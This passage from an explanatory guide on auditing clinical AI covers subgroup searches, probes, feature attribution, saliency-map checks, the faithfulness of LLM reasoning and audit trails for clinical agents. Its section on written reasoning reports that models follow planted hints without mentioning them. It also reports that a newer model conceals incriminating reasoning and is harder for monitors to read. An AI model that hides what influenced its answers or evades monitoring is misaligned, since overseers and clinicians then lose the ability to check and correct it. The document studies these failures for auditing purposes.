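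The auditor cannot conclude from this that the true detection rate is 65%, or that the system caused the misses. Patients who can't leave their beds are often older and frailer, and their fractures may be harder for anyone to see. Comparing the system with radiologists on the same 40 images would help identify the cause. If the radiologists found 36 of the fractures, the images were readable and the system has a problem with them. If they also found only 26, improving the images may help the hospital more than improving the model.

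How many more patients the hospital needs depends on the question. To estimate the sensitivity to within five percentage points either way, it would need about 350 patients with fractures on portable X-rays. About 160 would give it a four-in-five chance of showing that the sensitivity is below 75%, if it is really 65%. If one in ten X-rayed patients has a fracture, and a fifth of all patients have portable X-rays, the hospital would have to go through about 8,000 patients to find those 160. It would do better to search its archive for known fractures on portable images, which is valid here because sensitivity depends only on patients who have the fracture.

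The auditor should compare false alarms in the same way. The hospital could catch more fractures by lowering the threshold for portable images, but this would also cause more false alarms, and the table doesn't show how many.

### Groups that nobody named in advance

The auditor had planned to check the portable machine, but a model may also fail in a group that nobody thought to check, such as patients with a particular pair of illnesses. Researchers call this hidden stratification. An expert can look for such groups by reading the errors one at a time, but this is slow and depends on the expert noticing the pattern.

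*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), whose team included researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, describes an automated search called AFISP. The user supplies a finished model, a test set and a list of patient characteristics. From those characteristics, the software estimates the model's expected performance on each patient and groups the patients with the worst 50%, 20% or 5% of estimates into a subset. The user picks a subset in which performance has dropped too far. A second algorithm then looks for short descriptions of the patients in it, each using up to three characteristics.

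One audit used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics to search for groups of patients in whom a model that predicts deterioration performed poorly. The model looked excellent overall, with an AUROC of 0.986, but this fell to 0.919 in the 5% of patients for whom it performed worst. The search found 13 groups, and the lowest AUROC was 0.81, among 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the groups were defined by more than one characteristic, so checking age, sex and each illness separately could have missed them.

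Slice Finder, an older method, instead tested all 34,716 groups that could be described with one or two characteristics. It reported 748 with poor performance, including all 13 that AFISP had found, and most of the rest resembled one of those 13. The shorter list is easier to read but may leave out a group that matters.

Any search on this scale will also turn up groups that look bad by chance. At the usual 5% cut-off, 34,716 separate tests would give about 1,700 false findings even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Subbaswamy and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A hospital that can't do this properly should treat its findings as tentative and test them on new patients. The gap between the two X-ray machines would still be statistically significant after correcting for 20 comparisons, but not for several hundred.

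A low AUROC in a group doesn't always mean the model has a fault. Subbaswamy and colleagues judged each group against 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model on all patients. Several of the groups they found, such as people with sepsis or acute respiratory failure, are very ill, and it may be hard for any model to tell which of them will get worse. But part of the problem was fixable in the group where the model did worst. When they retrained the model with more patients from that group, its AUROC improved both there and overall.

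The search can only find problems linked to the characteristics someone chose to include. If the hospital didn't record which machine took each X-ray, the search can't identify the portable one as the problem.

### Altered inputs and the test for shortcuts

The auditor can change the image and rerun the system to find out whether it responds to something other than the bone. Liu and colleagues list adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make the system fail, alongside error analysis and subgroup tests. For the fracture detector, this could mean covering the metal side markers, cropping the edges or changing the brightness. None of these changes affects whether the hip is broken, so the output should stay about the same. The auditor can also cover the hip itself. If the system still reports a fracture, it must be using something else in the image.

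However, an altered image can mislead the auditor. Models become unpredictable on inputs unlike their training data, and a black square on an X-ray may be unlike anything in that data. As a control, the auditor can cover a patch of the same size in an empty part of the image. If that changes the output just as often, the model is reacting to the black square itself, and the test doesn't show whether it relies on the markers.

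Another test for shortcuts uses a small second model, usually called a probe. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and calculates its output from that list. The auditor leaves the fracture detector unchanged, runs X-rays from several hospitals or scanners through it, and saves the list for each image. The auditor then trains the probe to predict the hospital or scanner from the list alone, and tests it on images that weren't used to train it.

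If the probe does no better than guessing, the detector probably isn't relying on which hospital the image came from, at least not in any form that a simple model can extract. If the probe does well, the detector's representation contains information about the hospital, but the detector may not use that information to predict fractures.

One reason is that a probe can infer the hospital from whether the patient has the disease. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, about a third of those from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, but almost none of those from the National Institutes of Health did. If the representation recorded only whether the patient had pneumonia, a probe given equal numbers of X-rays from each hospital could guess "Mount Sinai" for every pneumonia case and the other hospital for the rest. It would be right about 66% of the time, even though the pneumonia model had learned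 exactly what it should. The auditor can remove this effect by giving the probe the same proportion of ill patients from each hospital.

Networks also keep information they don't need. An untrained network, whose parameters are still random, may preserve enough of the image for a probe to identify the scanner, so the auditor should run the probe on one for comparison. And a model could use the scanner's identity harmlessly, for instance to correct for a machine that produces darker images.

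The auditor needs to know whether the output changes when the hospital information does. In many networks the last step is a weighted sum, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the internal representation, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and *s* the score. The auditor can use a simple probe to look for a direction *v* in the representation that separates one hospital from another. Moving a patient's representation a distance *t* along *v* changes the score by *t*(*w* · *v*). If *w* · *v* is close to zero, the last step barely uses the hospital information the probe found. If it is large, the detector may be relying on a shortcut, although *v* may also carry real signs of disease. A probe can also miss other directions that carry the same hospital information. The auditor should therefore confirm a suspicious result by testing altered images or comparing scores for similar patients at different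 hospitals.

### The report and the decision

The auditor now writes up the findings against the pass marks set at the start of the audit. A useful report gives the version, threshold, dates and patients behind each result. The auditor also revises the scores in the list of possible failures. For example, missed fractures on portable X-rays had a likelihood score of 4 because of a line in a datasheet, and the auditor now has 14 actual cases to base it on.

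The hospital can't retrain the model, but it can choose where to use it. It could use the system only for fixed machines and have a radiologist read portable images first, as before. It could ask the developer for a version trained on portable X-rays and repeat the tests on it. Or it could not use the system. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says health staff can use audit results to improve a technology's safety or to withdraw it completely.

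Restricting the system is probably the best choice here, because the evidence against it concerns one machine and the pass mark is decisive. The decision would be harder if the patients for whom the system performs poorly were difficult to recognise at the bedside. A rule such as "ignore the alert if the patient has anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease" works only if a busy doctor remembers it and the anaemia is already in the record.

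The developer should hear about the result in any case, because other hospitals that use the product may have portable machines too. University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) recommends that users and developers share responsibility for monitoring and auditing.

### Monitoring after launch

A model can get worse without anyone changing it, which is called drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists causes such as new patients, new devices, new coding systems and changes in how common a disease is. The auditor has to decide in advance how to watch for drift.

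Checking calibration often reveals a decline in a model's performance early. If a risk model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 5%, about 50 of them should fall ill. If 80 do, the model is now underestimating the risk by more than a third, even though its AUROC might not have changed. The hospital can repeat this comparison every month if it learns the outcomes soon enough.

For a system that raises alerts, staff should count how many each doctor receives per shift and what share are correct. Too many false alarms can make people distrust other AI tools as well. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups in 2025 with 19 people connected to the Texas Medical Center in Houston, described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*. Participants cited the Epic sepsis model as an example of how poor local validation leads to alarm fatigue, and then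 to distrust of the next AI tool.

A hospital can easily count how often clinicians reject the system's advice, but this override rate is hard to interpret. If doctors dismiss 90% of alerts, the alerts may be bad, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. If they dismiss almost none, the system may be very good, or the doctors may be following it without thinking. The hospital needs to look up what happened to a sample of patients whose alerts were followed, patients whose alerts were dismissed, and patients who had no alert. It needs the last group to find fractures that both the system and the doctor missed.

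A good system can also appear to lose accuracy because doctors act on its alerts. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never deteriorates, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

A new software version needs to be tested again. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, recommends renewed validation after any material update and a rollback plan that the hospital prepares before launch. A practical first step is to keep the original test cases and run them through the new version before it goes live. The new version may still find 170 of the 200 fractures but miss a different 30.

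The hospital also needs a threshold for switching the system off, which is difficult to set well. Suppose it sees 20 fractures a month and decides to stop if the system misses six or more, a sensitivity of 70% or less. A system whose true sensitivity is still 85% would reach that threshold by chance in about 7% of months, making at least one needless shutdown in a year more likely than not. Yet a system whose sensitivity had really fallen to 70% would reach it in only 58% of months. Pooling several months of cases makes both needless shutdowns and missed failures less likely, but exposes patients to a failing system for longer. One solution is to review recent cases after a mild warning and shut the system down automatically only after a severe failure.

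Published research offers little guidance on what to measure and when to act. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 relevant sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on which measures or statistical methods to use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, still lists as open questions which measurements should trigger action and how to check calibration and subgroups when outcomes are delayed or rare.

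### How many hospitals do this

The best national figures come from a regular American Hospital Association survey. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses in a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from one quick check to the whole procedure above.

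More recent evidence suggests that some kind of check before launch is now common, at least among organisations that agree to interviews. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* covers interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI from outside companies, 92% said they had evaluated it. But only 44% of the leaders reported having a dedicated testing environment. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, while others meant assessing accuracy, bias and drift over time.

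Monitoring after launch seems to be much rarer. In Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), 75% of respondents reported no routine monitoring of drift or performance, and 82% reported no routine monitoring of bias after the first validation. Also, 84% said their organisations did not record overrides consistently, which would make the override checks above impossible. The source is a market-research press release that also promotes a 90-day plan for fixing these problems, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives no figure but states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

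Published studies have similar gaps. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published by February 2025. Of the 20 with relevant information, eight tested a system live or prospectively and seven used only past data. The review's list of persistent problems includes weak plans for monitoring drift and too little work on reducing inequities.

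The starkest figure, which is also the most thinly sourced, comes from *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026). The article describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil, a doctor who writes about health AI, doesn't name the review, and his headline claims more than the review found, because a hospital may have a monitoring committee that its paper didn't mention. Still, if oversight had been a large part of these projects, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have described it.

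## Can an explanation show what a decision rested on?

To find out what the fracture detector relied on, the auditor had to cover parts of X-rays and rerun the system. Many products attach an explanation to each output, such as a list of influential findings, a heat map or a few paragraphs of reasoning. These would be quicker to read, but an auditor can use them only if they are faithful, meaning that they show what the output was based on. Nobody can tell that by reading them, because a medically sensible explanation may accompany an output that came from a shortcut.

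Researchers therefore test explanations by experiment. They change something cited in the explanation as a reason and see whether the output changes, or they add something that does change the output and see whether the explanation includes it.

### Sharing out a risk score

Feature attribution scores each input in one patient's data by how far it pushed the model's output up or down. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) discusses two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, which researchers have applied to heart risk and cancer prognosis. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

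For input *i* out of a set *N* of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs, including the empty group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*, so the last bracket is the rise in output when *i* joins them. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of adding the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise from adding *i* across all these orders.

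A hypothetical model predicts a patient's risk of dying based on two findings, old age and raised lactate (a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen).

| | Younger patient | Old patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 10% | 20% |
| Raised lactate | 30% | 60% |

The patient is old and has raised lactate, so her risk is 60%. The two inputs can be added in either order, and both orders count equally. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 10% to 30%, or 20 points. Adding it after age raises the risk from 20% to 60%, or 40 points. Lactate gets the average, 30 points. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20. Together with the starting 10%, these points add up to 60%.

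"Lactate: 30 points" describes the model's arithmetic. It doesn't mean that lactate causes 30 points of the patient's risk, or that lowering it with a drug would remove them, because lactate may only be a sign of the underlying illness. It also doesn't show how the model would respond to a normal lactate result, which would lower its output by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. In the pneumonia data, a faithful attribution would have shown asthma lowering the risk, and a doctor who took this as a medical effect would have concluded that asthma protects people.

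The credits also don't show how findings combine. In the first model, 20 of the 50 points appear only when a patient has both findings. A different model, with a risk of 40% for lactate alone and 30% for age alone, would produce the same credits of 30 and 20, even though its two effects just add up.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so another choice is what to put in its place. The example compared the patient with someone who had neither finding, but software often uses an average over other patients. If half of all patients had raised lactate and half were old, with the two independent, the starting risk would be 30%, and lactate would get 17.5 points and age 12.5. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor comparing two attributions needs to know which starting point each one used.

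The exact calculation needs the output for every group of inputs, which is four outputs here but more than a million with 20 inputs. Software therefore often has to approximate, and Sonna and Grastien object that the approximations can miss complex interactions and have no formal guarantees. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that SHAP and LIME don't reveal the association a model has learned, so a doctor who sees sensible findings on the list may wrongly assume the reasoning was sensible too. The method also covers only the inputs. Even a perfect attribution would have missed the fault in the care-management algorithm, whose label was cost instead of illness.

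### What was enough, and what would have to change

Sonna and Grastien prefer abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of the patient's findings that guarantee the model's decision, whatever the values of the other inputs. Suppose the hospital raises an alert at a risk of 25%. Raised lactate guarantees an alert, because the risk is then at least 30% at any age. The explanation is therefore "raised lactate" alone, even though age has 20 Shapley points. If the threshold were 50%, the explanation would have to include both raised lactate and age.

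Sonna and Grastien use this to compare a model with medical practice. Some symptoms are enough on their own for a doctor to make a diagnosis. When a patient has such a symptom, the algorithm looks for an explanation of the model's diagnosis that leaves the symptom out, and counts the case as misaligned if it finds one. This seems too strict. With the alert threshold at 15%, either old age or raised lactate would be enough to trigger an alert, and a model that responds to both still uses the lactate. The approach also depends on a good list of decisive symptoms. When no experts are available, Sonna and Grastien suggest extracting candidate rules from the training data, but warn that someone must then check that the rules make clinical sense.

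A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. This patient's alert has two at the 50% threshold, since it would disappear if her lactate were normal or if she were younger. The software has to select which to show, and nobody can act on the one about her age. The one about lactate describes the model, not her illness. A treatment that lowered her lactate to normal would turn off the alert even if it did not improve her prognosis.

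An auditor can easily check a counterfactual by entering the changed case and rerunning the model. The auditor should also ask a clinician whether such a patient could exist, because a model's output for an impossible combination of findings reveals little about how it behaves on real patients.

### Heat maps and redrawn images

Some heat maps show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the coarser patterns in a late layer of the network, so its maps look like blurred patches. With either method, a bright patch over the lung could reflect a tumour, a chest drain or the sharpness of the image.

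*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), introduced a simple test of whether a map depends on the model. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, stayed much the same and somewhat resembled the output of software that only traces the edges in a picture. Such a map can look convincing on an X-ray because doctors expect to see something at the edges of organs. A map that passes the test depends on the model, but it could still be a poor guide to what the model used.

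In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) had radiologists outline the abnormalities on chest X-rays and measured how well seven heat-map methods picked out the same areas. All seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it fell furthest behind the benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

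This result is a good reason not to use a heat map to locate disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether the map is faithful. If a model relied on the metal marker in the corner, a faithful map would highlight the marker and score badly against the radiologists' outlines, while a map that matched the outlines would be misleading. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to cover the highlighted region and rerun the model, with the control patch described earlier.

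Redrawing an image until a model's prediction changes can show what changed in the image as well as where. DeGrave and colleagues first did this with COVID-19 X-rays, then applied the method to skin cancer in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (published online in 2023). They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, and dermatologists described how the versions of each picture differed. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the mole's pigment pattern, but also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

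A heat map could hardly have revealed the colour balance, which is a property of the whole picture. But the network that redraws the pictures may change several things at once, including some that the classifier ignores, and the result depends on what the dermatologists notice. An auditor who suspects that colour balance affects the score should alter only that in ordinary photographs and check whether the score changes.

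### Models that people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that most of the effort spent explaining such models is misplaced. A separate explanation can't fully match a complicated model, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin recommends models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few whole-number points. She disputes the common belief that these models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or a lab result.

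The readable pneumonia model supports her view for that kind of data, because it ranked patients about as well as the competing models did. A readable model's explanation is its actual calculation, so there is no doubt that the explanation is faithful.

The argument is harder to apply to images. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel could describe exactly how a model decides and still be useless to a radiologist. A readable image model therefore first needs some way to turn pixels into meaningful features, and that step may be opaque. Large models are also hard to follow, even when each rule is readable, because nobody can keep 300 interacting rules in mind. And a vendor can treat even a simple formula as a trade secret, which leaves the hospital no better off than with an opaque model.

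Reading a model also doesn't show why a pattern is in the data. Someone who didn't know how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma could have read the asthma rule and approved it.

### An LLM's written reasoning

An LLM can explain itself in ordinary words. Reasoning models generate a reasoning trace before the visible answer, which often comes with a short justification. The trace is also an output, and nothing guarantees that it contains whatever changed the result, though it may seem like good evidence because it comes before the answer.

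The usual test of an explanation is to add a hint to the question, such as a statement that an expert favours option B. If the model then switches to B, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

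Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 general and scientific questions. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. About 87.5% of traces contained keywords acknowledging the hint, compared with only 28.6% of visible answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, although the visible answers are also shorter and so leave more out. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

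Explanations can also be unfaithful when questions contain no artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined standard questions without such hints and found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

#### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues used 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and added a line that presented a wrong option as correct. GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Claude's score still fell by 69 percentage points, compared with 65 for GPT-5 and 74 for Gemini.

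A medical record can contain a wrong answer to a doctor's question. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, give the example of a diagnostic error that staff copy from note to note until it looks like confirmed history. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the claim and 49% after the assertion. An assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 for an assertion from a patient.

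They then checked 1,153 of the questions to see whether the models mentioned the sentence. Two of their three models expose their reasoning, and those traces mentioned it 81% to 98% of the time. Visible answers were much less informative, especially after a bare assertion, which GPT-5.4's answers mentioned only 13% of the time. Of its answers that didn't mention the assertion, 61% had followed it. (These rates include cases where the sentence changed nothing, so they aren't directly comparable with Young's.)

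An input can also affect a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small model reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence in the question. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The wrong answer became more likely as they included more of the trace. Someone reading such a trace would see an argument leading to a wrong conclusion, with no sign that the sentence had influenced it.

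They also tested whether another LLM, acting as a monitor, could spot the steered decisions. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean cases by mistake, the monitor caught 78% of steered decisions from one model's trace and at most 32% from any visible answer. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 decisions were steered, the monitor would catch 39 from the traces and at most 16 from the visible answers, with about 48 false alarms either way. Hospitals will often have only the visible answers, because the companies behind the leading models withhold the full traces.

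#### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Another test is to remove a finding that the explanation cites and ask the model the question again. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the words behind one reasoning step at a time, and the answer changed for about 10% of the steps. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six models and 150 questions, and the answer changed for 23.3% of the cited concepts. Their preprint is small and some of its tables are inconsistent with each other, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

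Both groups take such results as signs that much of the cited evidence played no causal part, but a model can use a finding without needing it to reach the same decision. When the invented risk model raises alerts at 15%, removing either old age or raised lactate alone leaves the alert in place, so the model would score zero on this test although it uses both findings. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones, perhaps because the correct answers came mostly from easy questions with more clues than the model needed.

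Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. These rates come from groups of very different sizes, since each model had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly. Overall accuracy fell slightly when they removed evidence.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoid part of this difficulty by checking whether a model's reasoning reflects a change to the question. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but the model went on discussing the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits.

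Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. Reasoning about a patient the edited question no longer describes is harder to excuse. In roughly another one in six cases, the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edit, so a doctor reading it couldn't find out why the advice was different.

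Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and let the models continue. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points in 11 of 14 models. But the models could still see the question, so they may have worked out the answer again. The researchers call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't affect the answer, and distinguish it from reasoning that misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check an answer, as a textbook would. Most of the models were small, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o, are no longer the latest, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

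#### Newer models may be harder to read

There is some evidence that this kind of checking is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that monitorability has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a problem by reading a model's reasoning. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

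OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. None of this measures how faithfully Astra explains a diagnosis, but OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's reasoning.

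Future model designs could make this more pressing. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts it interviewed mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't follow the reasoning steps at all.

### Tracing what happens inside a model

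Researchers can also skip the model's own account and examine its internal calculations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. The team therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others in producing the output.

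The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on that model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin", and the graph included a step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step, though a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

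The paper applies the same method to a diagnosis, in a passage that the Korean blog life-explorer quotes. The patient's symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure, and the model had to suggest what else to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia and for gallbladder and bile duct disease were active in the model. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease.

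This is better evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed basis of the answer inside the model and the answer changed as they expected. The experiment shows that a representation of pre-eclampsia influenced the suggested question in this case, but not that the model would diagnose pre-eclampsia reliably or reach its answer the same way for the next patient.

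Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model is imperfect, and it copies the original model's attention patterns (which determine how information moves between words) without explaining them. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a patient's race played no part in a decision just because no feature for race appears in the graph.

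### What an auditor may conclude

Each kind of explanation supports a different and rather narrow conclusion, and needs its own check.

| Explanation | What an auditor may infer | Check to make with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs moved this output, compared with a stated starting point | Change the leading inputs, singly and together, and rerun |
| Abductive explanation | These findings were enough for the decision | Vary the other inputs and confirm that the decision stays the same |
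| Counterfactual | This change would alter the decision | Rerun the changed case and ask whether such a patient could exist |
| Heat map | Where in the image the influence came from, if the method passes the randomisation test | Cover that region, then an equal patch elsewhere |
| Redrawn image | Which visible features may drive the classifier | Change one feature at a time in real images |
| Readable model | Exactly how the inputs produce the output | Have clinicians review the rules, and test outcomes |
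| Written reasoning | An improper influence it mentions is worth investigating; silence proves nothing | Change or remove the cited evidence and rerun several times |
| Internal tracing | A concept contributed to the output in the cases traced | Suppress it in the original model, with an unrelated concept as a control |

A hospital can run most checks that involve changing inputs if the vendor lets it submit altered cases. It can't randomise a network's parameters or suppress internal features without the developer's help, so it should ask the developer for the results of those tests before relying on a heat map or a tracing study. For an LLM, the auditor should also run the original question several times, because if the answer varies between identical runs, a change after removing a finding may be due to chance.

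Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from whether it helps a doctor notice a wrong answer. Either way, the hospital should store the explanation in the audit trail, labelled as what the clinician saw, not as the reason for the output.

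## How are the decisions of AI agents recorded and reviewed?

An AI agent might read a patient's history, order a blood test, look at the result and order a scan before naming a diagnosis. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. The cause is a pulmonary embolism, although the pain looks like a complication of the surgery. An agent that stops at the first plausible diagnosis will miss the embolism, and an auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell where the work-up went wrong.

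Each action also changes what the agent can know later. If it skips a test on the first day, it may lack the evidence it needs on the second. Small failure rates add up, so an agent that makes a safe choice 90% of the time gets through four steps safely only about 66% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The final answer can be right even when the route to it was dangerous. For example, an agent may correctly diagnose a heart condition at discharge after leaving out a drug the patient needed on the first day.

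### What the audit trail must hold

Legal logging duties aside, a reviewer needs at least the following for every step.

| Record | What the reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|
| Evidence available, and when each item arrived | Judging the decision without hindsight |
| Options considered, including rejected ones | Finding tests and treatments the agent left out |
| Action taken, any rule behind it, and the result | Following the case from one step to the next |
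| Version of the model, prompt and tools | Rerunning the step on the same system |
| Human intervention: who, when and in what words | Separating the agent's own choices from the effects of a correction |

The system has to save its outputs during the case, because a hospital may not be able to regenerate them. Bao and colleagues ran each of their systems five times per case because identical requests did not always return identical answers. They also reworded the questions, reordered the options and reformatted the patient record. Across 14 such variants, average accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Although the average changed little, the answer for an individual patient may still differ, so the log should also include the exact prompt.

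Most current agents write their reasoning and actions as text. This transcript shows what the agent did but, like any written reasoning from an LLM, may leave out what influenced a decision.

### Replaying a case one day at a time

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, audited whole trajectories by replaying 300 cases: 96 admissions to the cardiology ward of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 American cardiology admissions from the research database MIMIC-IV, and 108 written teaching cases from a public benchmark, ASCENT. They tested seven AI systems on the Chinese cases and four of those seven on the other two sets as well. The systems included single models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and workflows in which several copies of a model play different specialists.

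The researchers divided each hospital case into checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day with new results. At each checkpoint, the system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. It had to give a working diagnosis, choose tests and treatments, and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital. If the record didn't show when a result had arrived, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day, so that any error would make the evidence late rather than early. They also hid the doctors' assessments and plans from the system.

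When five of the systems received the complete record at every checkpoint, 51.2% of their intermediate decisions explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. The share of trajectories with an unacceptable decision was 88.7%, compared with 55.3% when evidence arrived in order. The share of acceptable final diagnoses was almost the same, at 77.8% and 77.4%, so an auditor who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed the difference in the decisions leading up to it. An LLM produced these scores.

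Chen and colleagues gave each decision two scores. Clinical validity runs from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (a credible risk of death or permanent injury). A decision gets the lowest validity score and the highest harm score among its parts, including necessary actions it left out. It counts as potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 (a credible risk of clinically significant harm, such as avoidable deterioration) or higher. A decision can score badly on one scale only, since an unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible treatment may carry a real risk.

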